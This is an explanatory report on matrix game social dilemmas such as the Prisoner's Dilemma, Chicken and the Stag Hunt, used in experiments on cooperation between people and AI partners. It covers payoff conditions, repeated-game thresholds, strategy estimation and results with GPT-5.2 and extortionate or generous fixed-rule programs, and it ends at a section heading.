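# Matrix Game Social Dilemmas as Tests of Cooperation Between People and AI Agents

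## What a matrix game social dilemma is

A matrix game social dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each has a reason to defect. The "matrix" is the table of payoffs that defines the game. Researchers have used such games since 1950 to study cooperation between people, and they now often replace one player with a computer program. They want to know whether people cooperate with the program, who takes advantage of whom, and how each player responds to the other's moves.

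Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran an experiment of this kind at two British university laboratories. In one round, a participant at a computer terminal picks A or B. GPT-5.2, a language model (an AI system trained on text that produces text), also picks A or B, and neither player sees the other's pick until both have chosen. A is the cooperative choice and B is defection. The round then pays points as follows, with the person's points first in each cell:

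| | Program cooperates (A) | Program defects (B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates (A)** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Person defects (B)** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

A point is worth £0.08 if the experimenters draw that game for payment. The person then earns £2.40 if both players cooperate, £2.96 for defecting while the program cooperates, nothing for cooperating while the program defects, and £1.36 if both defect. Whatever the other player does, the person earns more money and the program scores more points by defecting. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 17 points instead of the 30 each would get if both cooperated.

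### The four payoffs and the four conditions

Game theorists label the four payoffs by letter. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker's" payoff. In the table above, R = 30, S = 0, T = 37 and P = 17.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) counts a game of this form as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions.

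- R > P. Mutual cooperation pays better than mutual defection. This excludes games in which the players have nothing to gain by cooperating together, as they would if P were 35 in the table above.
- R > S. A cooperator does better with a cooperating partner than with a defecting one. This excludes games in which a lone cooperator comes out ahead, since nobody could then call that player exploited.
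- 2R > T + S. Two rounds of mutual cooperation pay a player more than one round of exploiting the partner and one of being the victim. This excludes games in which a pair does best by taking turns. If T were 70, players who alternated would average 35 points a round each, against 30 for steady cooperation.
- T > R, or P > S, or both. This excludes games in which cooperating is always at least as good for the player who does it. Such a game contains no dilemma.

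The third condition is equivalent to R − S > T − R, so the victim of a defection loses more than the defector gains. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 7 points and the partner loses 30, so the pair's total falls by 23.

The second condition follows from the other three. If T > R, the third condition can hold only when S is below R. If P > S, then R > S because R > P. The second condition is still worth stating because it defines exploitation in these games.

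### Greed and fear

The fourth condition contains two separate reasons to defect, which Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, measures as differences between payoffs. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss from being exploited instead of defecting too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words only for these payoff differences, which do not depend on what the player feels.

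The two quantities also show how a player's expectations bear on the choice. Suppose a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then earns qR + (1 − q)S on average, and defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P. The advantage of defecting is the difference:

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

The expected gain from defecting is greed weighted by the chance that the partner cooperates, plus fear weighted by the chance that the partner defects. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, greed is 7 and fear is 17. A person certain that GPT-5.2 will cooperate therefore expects to gain 7 points by defecting, and a person certain that it will defect expects to gain 17. Trusting GPT-5.2 more reduces the gain from defecting, but in a single round defecting always earns more points than cooperating.

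### Three canonical games

Greed and fear can occur separately. Leibo and colleagues give three standard examples, shown below. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player whose choices are listed on the left.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma: partner cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: partner defects | Chicken: partner cooperates | Chicken: partner defects | Stag Hunt: partner cooperates | Stag Hunt: partner defects |
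|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both greed (4 − 3 = 1) and fear (1 − 0 = 1). The participant and GPT-5.2 also play a Prisoner's Dilemma, with different payoffs. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. It contains greed (4 − 3 = 1) but no fear, because a player who meets a defector does better by giving way (1) than by crashing (0). In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch something smaller alone. A player gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator, since 3 is less than 4, but still has reason to fear hunting the stag alone.

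The order of the payoffs determines which of these games a table describes. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* gives the order for the Prisoner's Dilemma as T > R > P > S and for the Stag Hunt as R > T > P > S, so swapping the top two payoffs turns one game into the other. Swapping the bottom two payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma gives Chicken, T > R > S > P. The payoff names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma and fit the other games less well. In a Stag Hunt, for example, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns more by cooperating than by defecting for the "temptation" payoff.

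A self-interested player would make a dominant choice, meaning one that gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the partner does. Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it gives 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Chicken and the Stag Hunt have no dominant choice. In Chicken a player does better by doing the opposite of what the partner does, and in the Stag Hunt by doing the same.

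A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would. The Stag Hunt and Chicken each have two if players don't randomize their choices. In the Stag Hunt, these are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the difficulty is reaching the better one. In Chicken, one player defects and the other cooperates, so the players have to settle who gets 4 and who gets 1.

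With the numbers above, Chicken and the Stag Hunt each have a further equilibrium in which both players choose at random, cooperating half the time. The advantage of defecting is 2q − 1 in Chicken and 1 − 2q in the Stag Hunt, so when q is one half, neither choice is better than the other. If points are all that matter, someone who thinks that a program will probably cooperate should cooperate with it in a Stag Hunt but defect on it in Chicken. A finding that people expect machines to cooperate would therefore not by itself predict that people cooperate with machines.

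Definitions of "social dilemma" vary. Stark (2010) uses the term for games with an equilibrium that is not Pareto efficient, meaning that some other outcome is better for at least one player and worse for neither. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt meet this definition. Chicken meets it only because of the equilibrium in which both players choose randomly, which pays each player 2 on average, while mutual cooperation would pay 3. Its two other equilibria are efficient, since any move away from them hurts the player who was getting 4. This report uses the four inequalities as its definition, which include Chicken without relying on its random equilibrium.

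Having three games is useful for research on people and machines mainly because defection means something different in each. A person who defects on a program in a Prisoner's Dilemma may want to exploit it or may be guarding against exploitation, and we can't tell which from one choice. In Chicken, only the wish to exploit gives a player reason to defect, while in the Stag Hunt only the need for protection does. These distinctions are imperfect because people can care about things that the payoff table leaves out. For example, a player who defects on a cooperator in the Stag Hunt gives up a point but finishes 3 to 0 ahead, which might appeal to someone who mainly wants to beat the machine.

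### Where the games came from

The Prisoner's Dilemma began as an experiment in January 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, had two people play the same matrix game a hundred times (Roth, 1993, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*). The players could communicate only through their choices. Mutual cooperation paid one player half a penny a round and the other a penny, while mutual defection paid them nothing and half a penny, respectively. Although the two players' payoffs differed, each player's own payoffs met all four of the conditions above.

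Dresher and Flood picked the game because they expected it to be a hard test for the Nash equilibrium. Constant defection, the equilibrium prediction, would have earned one player nothing and the other $0.50 over a hundred rounds. Constant cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00. They earned $0.40 and $0.65, well above the prediction but well short of full cooperation. Roth notes that later experimenters have found the same pattern many times. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the standard theory. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners.

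The longer name, "matrix game social dilemma", is much more recent. Leibo and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, use it to distinguish these games from the sequential games they introduce, in which cooperating takes many steps. They credit their version of the four inequalities to the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, so the definition was used in social science before it was applied to AI agents.

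### One round or many

John Nash, whose equilibrium Dresher and Flood were testing, objected to their interpretation. He argued that a hundred rounds with the same partner amount to one large game with many moves, because each player can react to what the other has done. Dresher and Flood printed his comment but kept their own view. Nash's point has held up better, and researchers have had to address it in nearly every experiment since.

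In a one-shot game, two players play once, so neither can respond to what the other does. In a repeated game, the same pair plays round after round, so a player can respond to a defection, which can make cooperation worthwhile even for someone who cares only about points. Anwar and Georgalos used repeated games with a continuation probability (δ) of 80%, meaning that after each round there was an 80% chance that the same pair would play another. This gives an average of five rounds. A supergame is one whole repeated game with one partner. Each participant played seven supergames and knew the continuation probability but not when any supergame would end.

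Researchers who want a series of separate games have to keep earlier games from influencing later ones. With people, they do this by rotating partners. This is easier with a program, which can be reset. Anwar and Georgalos reset GPT-5.2 before each supergame so that it had no memory of the earlier ones, but the human participant still remembers how the previous copy played.

### The machine partner

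"Playing against an AI" can mean playing against one of three quite different things.

The simplest AI partner is a program that follows a fixed rule. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses four common rules as opponents for a language model rather than a person. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. The other three rules are to always cooperate, to always defect, and to choose between the two at random with equal probability. Fixed rules give the experimenter full control, because the experimenter knows in advance how the program will respond to any sequence of moves or, for the random rule, how likely each response is.

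A learning algorithm changes its play as it gains experience. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained against one another estimate how much reward each action will bring. They usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try one at random, and training then adjusts the estimates based on the rewards that followed. When a person plays with a partner like this, the person's moves help shape what the program does later. Some algorithms are designed specifically to cooperate. Baumann mentions one that uses signals to learn to cooperate with both people and other machines in repeated matrix games.

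The newest kind of partner is a language model such as GPT-5.2. It works from a written description of the game and the moves so far, and it can chat with the person if the experimenter allows. Its play may depend on the model version and the wording of its instructions, so Anwar and Georgalos used one fixed version of GPT-5.2 throughout. They caution that both players might behave differently with other models or prompts.

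The payoffs also play a different role for each kind of player. A person is paid for the points, a learning algorithm is built to increase them as its reward, and a language model receives them as numbers in a text. Tit-for-tat ignores the payoffs, so it would play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt in the same way. It is safest to treat greed and fear as descriptions of the person's incentives, and to check separately whether the program responds to payoffs.

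Writers often speak of human–AI "teams". In these games, a team is nearly always one person and one program, because the matrix has room for only two players. Baumann considers this a limitation, since many dilemmas outside the laboratory involve more than two parties. The word "team" can also mislead by suggesting a common goal. The players keep separate scores, and if they shared one, neither would have any reason to defect.

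## Theory: how payoffs and repetition separate reciprocity, enforcement and coordination

It is hard to tell from one cooperative choice why a player made it. A person who cooperates with a program may be practising reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Or the person may be trying to coordinate, which means settling on the same stable outcome as the program when there are several. Norm enforcement can also sustain cooperation, if players give up some of their own payoff to punish conduct that breaks a shared expectation. Experimenters can't observe these motives directly, but they can change the payoffs or the number of rounds in a way that should matter for one motive and not the others, and see whether behaviour changes.

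### Reciprocity and the value of future rounds

In the game that Anwar and Georgalos used (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0 and δ = 0.8), repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, but only if the partner's later moves depend on what the player does now.

If each round has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, a pair plays 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average. That chance stays the same however long the pair has played, so a player in any round can expect four more on average.

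A partner who uses grim trigger cooperates until the player defects once, then defects for the rest of the supergame. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns 30 points in each of five expected rounds, or 150. A player who defects from the start earns 37 points once and then 17 in each of four expected rounds, or 105. The defector gains 7 points in the first round but loses 13 in each of the four expected rounds that follow, or 52 in total.

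For any payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is at least as good as defecting when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, the threshold is 7/20 = 0.35. Dal Bó and Fréchette derive the same condition in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) and note that grim trigger is the strongest punishment available. So if δ is below 0.35, no threat of later defection can sustain mutual cooperation between two players who care only about their own expected points.

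An experimenter can therefore isolate reciprocity by keeping the payoff table fixed and changing δ, say from 0.2 to 0.8. A person who cooperates out of concern for the partner's points has much the same reason to do so at either value, since defecting still lowers a cooperating partner's score by 30 points. More cooperation at 0.8 would suggest that people are responding to the prospect of later rewards and punishments.

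Another test compares a random ending with a fixed one. If both players know which round is last, neither can respond to a defection in it, so a player who cares only about points defects there. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) pools data that include this comparison between human pairs. In games with a random ending and δ = 0.75, people cooperated in 35% or 36% of their choices, depending on the payoffs. In games of the same expected length with a fixed ending, they cooperated in 24% or 25%. Cooperation was lower with a fixed ending, as the theory predicts, but people plainly didn't follow the reasoning all the way back to the first round.

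### How confident a player must be

The threshold of 0.35 assumes that the player knows the partner will use grim trigger. A person who meets a stranger or an unfamiliar program doesn't know this. If a player must choose between grim trigger and constant defection, and thinks the partner is using one of the two, the player's expected points for a whole supergame are as follows.

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
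|---|---|---|
| **Player uses grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

The 68 comes from earning nothing in the first round and 17 in each of the next four. Two constant defectors each earn 17 in all five rounds, for a total of 85 each.

Let p be the chance that the partner uses grim trigger. The player should cooperate if

150p + 68(1 − p) > 105p + 85(1 − p).

This simplifies to 45p > 17(1 − p), or p > 17/62, which is about 0.27. A player who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of meeting a cooperative partner should start by cooperating. The 17 points are fear, a loss that a cooperator takes in only one round because grim trigger defects from then on. The 45 points are the 52 points of future cooperation that a defector loses, minus the 7 points of greed.

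Game theorists also use a stricter threshold, which they call risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks that the partner is equally likely to use either strategy. Setting p to one half gives

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) = 24/37, or about 0.65.

This threshold depends on S, unlike the threshold of 0.35, because a player who is unsure of the partner could be exploited. The table shows how the necessary belief falls in the example as supergames get longer.

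| Continuation probability (δ) | Expected rounds | Chance of grim trigger that makes cooperation worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.13 |

Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would not change these numbers, because both strategies make the same moves against a constant defector and always cooperate with each other.

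The calculation leaves out infinitely many other strategies. Some equilibria involve partial forgiveness. Anwar and Georgalos describe one in which both players use memory-one strategies, where the chance of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the last round. Each player always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after mutual defection. If only one of them cooperated, each cooperates in the next round with probability 17/24. This equilibrium exists at δ = 24/37, the same value as the risk-dominance threshold. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, so theory alone doesn't determine whether a pair will cooperate.

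### Coordination and the Stag Hunt

The supergame payoffs above are ordered 150 > 105 > 85 > 68, as in a Stag Hunt. Each round is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the choice between the two strategies is now a coordination problem. A player who expects the other to play grim trigger gains nothing by defecting, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise describe repeated games with a high enough δ as, in a way, coordination games.

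An experimenter can isolate the fear of meeting a defector with a one-shot Stag Hunt, where players gain nothing by defecting against a cooperator and cannot respond to each other's moves.

Stag is the better choice when the advantage of defecting, q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S), is below zero. Here q is again the chance that the partner cooperates. Solving for q gives

q > (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)].

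With the canonical payoffs (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1), the necessary belief is 1/2. An experimenter can change this threshold without removing either equilibrium. Lowering T to 2 reduces it to 1/3, and raising T to 3.5 increases it to 2/3. If most people choose stag with a program when T is 2 but hunt alone when T is 3.5, their confidence that the program will choose stag is probably between 1/3 and 2/3. Asking them directly what they expect would still be sensible, because some may hunt alone to finish ahead of the partner.

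### Why punishment by defection is ambiguous

In a bare two-by-two game, a player can punish the partner only by defecting, but players also defect for other reasons. If a program defects in one round and a person defects in the next, the person may be retaliating for the lost points, guarding against another defection, or trying to enforce a norm so that the program, or whoever runs it, learns that defection has consequences.

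The example's payoffs don't separate these motives, because defecting protects the person, earns them more points in that round and harms the program. The person's defection lowers the program's score by 20 points if the program defects again and by 30 if it cooperates.

Norm enforcement, as defined above, requires the punisher to give up some payoff. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma never lowers a player's payoff in that round, so a punisher can lose points only in later rounds, and any loss depends on what the partner would have done otherwise. Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other. The retaliator gets 37, then 0, then 37 again, which is worth about 103 points over the expected remainder of the supergame. Overlooking the accident would have restored mutual cooperation, worth 150 points, so the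 retaliator loses about 47. Against a partner who has switched to permanent defection, retaliating loses nothing and is the best reply. An experimenter who sees only the moves doesn't know which of these partners the player had in mind.

Other payoff tables make the motive for defecting somewhat clearer. In Chicken, a player who defects while expecting the partner to defect again gives up a point to harm the partner, so self-protection can't explain the choice. In the Stag Hunt, a player gives up a point by defecting when they expect the partner to go back to cooperating. But neither game separates retaliation from norm enforcement, because people may give up points for revenge as readily as for a principle. For this reason, some experimenters add a stage in which players can give up some of their own points to reduce someone else's.

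### Measuring what a pair does

The simplest measure of reciprocity is the rate at which a player cooperates after the partner cooperated, minus the rate at which the player cooperates after the partner defected. This difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for someone who always cooperates or who chooses at random.

Pooling players can make this measure badly misleading. Suppose two people each play five rounds with a tit-for-tat program. One always cooperates and the other always defects, so neither reciprocates. The program cooperates with the first person throughout, and that person cooperates in all four rounds that follow a cooperative move. The program cooperates with the second person only in the first round, so that person defects once after cooperation and three times after defection. Together, the two people cooperate in four of five rounds after cooperation and in none of three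 after defection. The difference of 0.8 comes from the program's reciprocity but would be wrongly attributed to the people.

Dal Bó and Fréchette object on similar grounds to explaining each move by the previous round. The partner's last move depends partly on the player's own earlier moves, and some strategies look back further than one round. Under grim trigger, for instance, a player keeps defecting even after the partner cooperates again. Calculating the difference separately for each person removes the pooling problem. Pairing each person with a program that moves at random also removes it, because the program's moves can't depend on the person's.

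The mutual cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. It can't exceed either player's own cooperation rate, but it can be much lower. For two players who each cooperate in half the rounds, the mutual rate is 50% if they always cooperate in the same rounds and zero if they never do. Without chat, Anwar and Georgalos found individual cooperation of 49% among people and mutual cooperation of 45%, so the two players mostly cooperated in the same rounds.

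Joint efficiency measures how much of the available gain from cooperation the pair obtains:

(joint payoff − 2P)/(2R − 2P).

Mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1. This is equivalent to rescaling the payoffs so that P = 0 and R = 1, as Dal Bó and Fréchette do, and averaging the two players' results. In the example, a round in which one player exploits the other yields a total of 37 points and scores (37 − 34)/(60 − 34), or about 0.12. The same kind of round scores 0.5 in the canonical Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.83 in Chicken and 0.17 in the Stag Hunt, so efficiency is a poor way to compare behaviour across games. It also ignores who received the points. A report of joint efficiency should therefore include each player's own score, or a reader can't tell whether the program was exploiting the person.

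### Comparing kinds of pairs

Researchers also compare pairs of people, pairs of machines and mixed pairs in the same game. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two kinds, using machines that learn by Q-learning, the reward-estimating method described earlier. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. When the algorithms tried random moves more often during training, they cooperated more than people in the two versions with δ = 0.95 and the higher rewards for cooperation.

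The human and algorithm results aren't entirely comparable. People changed partners after every supergame, while each algorithm trained with one partner for up to a billion rounds. The human data also include the period when people were learning, which the algorithms' data leave out. Kasberger and colleagues addressed the first problem by changing the algorithms' partners too. People still cooperated more, but grim trigger, which the algorithms had hardly ever used with a fixed partner, became common in larger groups.

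Cooperation between machines doesn't guarantee cooperation with people. Some of these algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after a round in which both players chose the same move and defects otherwise. Two programs that use this strategy and start by cooperating will cooperate in every round. Against a person who always defects, such a program alternates between cooperation and defection. With the example's payoffs, the person averages 27 points a round and the program 8.5. Tit-for-tat would limit the same person to 17 points a round after the first round.

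Mixed pairs therefore need their own experiments. If cooperation in them differs from that in human pairs, it is still hard to tell whether people treat machines differently or the machine plays differently from a person. First-round choices help because the person has not yet seen how this partner plays. The person may still remember earlier supergames, so the first round of the first supergame provides the cleanest comparison.

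### Estimating strategies from moves

The strategy frequency estimation method tries to recover the rules behind the moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, introduced it for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas between people. The researcher draws up a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them throughout but sometimes makes a mistake, with probability γ. If a person plays n rounds and m of the moves match a strategy, the probability that someone using that strategy would produce this record is

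(1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m).

For each person, the researcher averages these probabilities over the candidate strategies, weighting each strategy by its share of the population. A computer then searches for the shares and mistake rate that make everyone's records together most likely.

Suppose that γ is 0.1 and that, over five rounds, a partner plays C, D, C, C, C and the person plays C, C, D, C, C, where C is cooperation and D is defection. The table gives the probability of this record under each of four strategies, and the probability of a record in which both players cooperate in every round.

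| Strategy | Prescribed moves when the partner defects once | Probability of that record | Probability if both always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, D, C, C | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C, C | 0.066 | 0.590 |
| Grim trigger | C, C, D, D, D | 0.007 | 0.590 |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D, D | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

One defection by the partner is enough to make tit-for-tat nine times as likely as unconditional cooperation. But if nobody defects, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all prescribe the same five moves. The probability of the record is then 0.590 times the combined share of the three strategies, plus a negligible amount for constant defection. Any division of that share among the three fits equally well, even all tit-for-tat or all unconditional cooperation, and a thousand more pairs with the same record wouldn't show which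 division is correct.

Strategies are especially hard to tell apart when the AI partner is cooperative, because people have few defections to respond to. Anwar and Georgalos calculate that 46.5% of the rounds in their experiment without chat followed a defection and could help to separate the strategies. When people could chat with GPT-5.2 before each supergame, cooperation was higher and the share of such rounds was only 15.8%.

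The problem is less severe when each person plays several supergames. If someone's moves match grim trigger in the few supergames that contain a defection, the method also assigns that person's uneventful supergames to grim trigger. Researchers can also ask people to write down a complete strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that estimates from moves broadly agreed with the strategies the same people selected. When one player is a program, the experimenter can also make it defect in a chosen round and observe the response, though this ends the pair's unbroken cooperation.

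The estimates also depend on which candidate strategies the researcher lists. If the researcher omits a common strategy, the method assigns most of its share to the listed strategy that resembles it most. For one version of the game in the 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette tried six candidates and estimated that 30% of people cooperated unconditionally. A later estimate for the same version, included in their survey, was zero with eleven candidates. Claims that people cooperate unconditionally with a machine deserve caution both for this reason and because of the lack of defections.

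Researchers also disagree about whether people use fixed rules at all. Breitmoser (2015) argued that most experienced players randomise after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that just five fixed strategies exactly reproduce 84% of play after the fourth supergame, counting only supergames that lasted more than one round. However, many of those supergames were short, and a short record is easy to match exactly. The share falls to 79% for supergames of more than two rounds.

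### What pairs of people do

The first experiments with random endings used machine partners. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan had people play against a pre-programmed strategy, and first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as δ went from 0.105 to 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute the small effect mainly to inexperience, since each person played only one supergame per condition. They fitted a statistical model to later experiments between people and applied it to Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. For the same change in δ, the predicted rise in cooperation was about 13 percentage points in the first supergame and 61 points in the fifteenth.

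The 2011 experiment shows how closely experienced people follow the belief threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 supergames each, with a new random partner every time. They fixed the payoffs T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R and δ. The table is sorted by the belief a player would need to cooperate.

| R | δ | Chance of grim trigger that makes cooperation worthwhile | First-round cooperation, all supergames |
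|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | None is enough | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 85% |

Cooperation rises almost steadily as the necessary belief falls. The fifth row has the same threshold as the worked example, so it is a reasonable benchmark. People in that version cooperated in 61% of first rounds and 59% of all rounds, but only 37% cooperated in the first round of the first supergame. Cooperation should therefore be lower in a study where people play a program only a few times, even if they treat the program exactly as they would a person.

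Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey finds the same general pattern in 157,170 choices from 15 papers. By the seventh supergame, first-round cooperation averaged 56% in games where cooperation was risk-dominant and 16% in the rest. Risk dominance still leaves much unexplained, because cooperation remained low in some games where it was risk-dominant. People mostly used constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation was rare, and win-stay, lose-shift never had a sizeable share.

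Experience also carries over from one partner to the next. People were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation with a new partner if their previous partner had opened that way. Resetting a program between supergames doesn't prevent this, so several supergames with a cooperative program may teach people to expect cooperation.

Nay and Vorobeychik pooled 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, including the six in the table above. Cooperation ranged from 10% to 78%. Their statistical model predicts a person's first move from the game's rules and payoffs. For later moves, it also uses the round number and both players' previous moves. It correctly predicted 86% of individual moves in versions that were not used to fit it. This is good evidence that people respond to the last round, but the model cannot distinguish players who retaliate from those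 who seek to protect themselves.

The range is so wide that no single cooperation rate can serve as "the human baseline". A fair comparison needs human pairs with similar payoffs, a similar δ and similar experience. Two of the pooled games with random endings have δ = 0.75 and payoffs fairly close to those in the worked example. People cooperated 36% of the time in one and 59% in the other. Anwar and Georgalos observed 49% with GPT-5.2 and no chat, which falls between these figures and so is not clear evidence that people cooperated less because their partner was a machine. They did not run human pairs without chat, which would have tested this directly.

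## Experiments with programs that follow a fixed rule

When two people play a repeated game, each adjusts to the other, so if cooperation falls, it is hard to tell who started it. A program with a fixed rule removes this problem because only the person can change how they play. If a pair cooperates more at the end than at the beginning, the person must have started to play differently, unless the rule includes random choices and the increase was due to chance.

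Knowing the program's rule also lets the experimenter calculate which reply would earn a person the most and how much the person gives up by playing differently. With a human partner, researchers can only estimate this. The calculation matters for studying punishment because retaliating against a program that always defects doesn't reduce a person's earnings. To test whether people will give up earnings to punish, an experimenter needs a program that takes advantage of them but still makes cooperation their most profitable reply.

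### Strategies that tie the two scores together

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a program following a fixed rule can make both players' average scores over a long game satisfy a fixed linear equation. They studied memory-one strategies, which consist of a rule for the first round and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. For some choices of these probabilities, the equation holds whatever the other player does, even if that player remembers more rounds or changes strategy often. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies because their proof works by making a determinant (a number calculated from a square table of numbers) equal to zero.

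Tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy that keeps the two scores equal. Other strategies in this class hold the partner's score at a chosen value between P, the payoff for mutual defection, and R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Extortionate strategies make the player's gain above P a fixed multiple of the partner's gain above P.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested four programs of this kind on people. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in units of €0.10. Their "strongly extortionate" program defects in the first round and then follows this rule:

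| Outcome of the last round | Chance that the program cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 (0.692) |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 |
| Only the person cooperated | 7/13 (0.538) |
| Both defected | 0 |

A short calculation shows what this rule does to the scores. Let a be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, b the share in which only the program does, and c the share in which only the person does. The program then cooperates in a + b of all rounds. According to its rule, it also cooperates in 9a/13 + 7c/13 of them. Over a long game these two expressions must be equal, which gives

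7c = 4a + 13b.

The program's average surplus over P is 2a − b + 4c, and the person's is 2a + 4b − c. Subtracting three times the person's surplus from the program's leaves 7c − 4a − 13b, which is zero. The program's surplus is therefore three times the person's, however the person plays.

If the person always cooperates, b is zero and there is no mutual defection, so a = 7/11 and c = 4/11. The program earns 41/11, or about 3.73 a round, and the person earns 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11. A person who always defects earns 1 a round, because this program never cooperates after mutual defection. The person earns the most by always cooperating, although this also gives the program its highest score.

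There is a limit to how much such a program can usefully take. If the multiple were ten instead of three, a person who always cooperated would earn 1.31 a round, not much more than the 1 they would earn by always defecting.

Generous strategies link the two players' scores relative to R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of P, the payoff for mutual defection. With the strongly generous program, the person's average score falls below R by one third as much as the program's does. The program therefore never outscores the person over a long game, and both earn 3 a round if the person always cooperates.

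### What people did

Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds with one of the four programs. The instructions did not specify the number of rounds or whether the partner was a person or a program. Six students took part at a time, separated by partitions, so many may have assumed they were playing one another.

The cooperation rates in the table come from a later reanalysis by McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

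| Program | People | Program's earnings per round if the person always cooperated | People's actual cooperation rate | Program's actual earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 37.3 cents | 29.6% | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 33.1 cents | 39.5% | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 30 cents | 64.8% | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 30 cents | 70.3% | 23.7 cents |

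The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as they are mathematically guaranteed to, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated with the extortionate programs about half as often as with the generous ones, and the gap widened during the game. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortionate programs went from 30% to 40%, a change that was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous one.

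Participants who played against the strongly extortionate program earned an average of €7.65. They would have earned about €11.20 by always cooperating and €6 by always defecting.

The size of the financial incentive doesn't explain the difference between programs. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would have earned a person about 9 cents more a round with the strongly extortionate program and about 8 cents more with the strongly generous one. People who responded only to money and understood both programs equally well should have cooperated with both.

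### Why people refused the profitable reply

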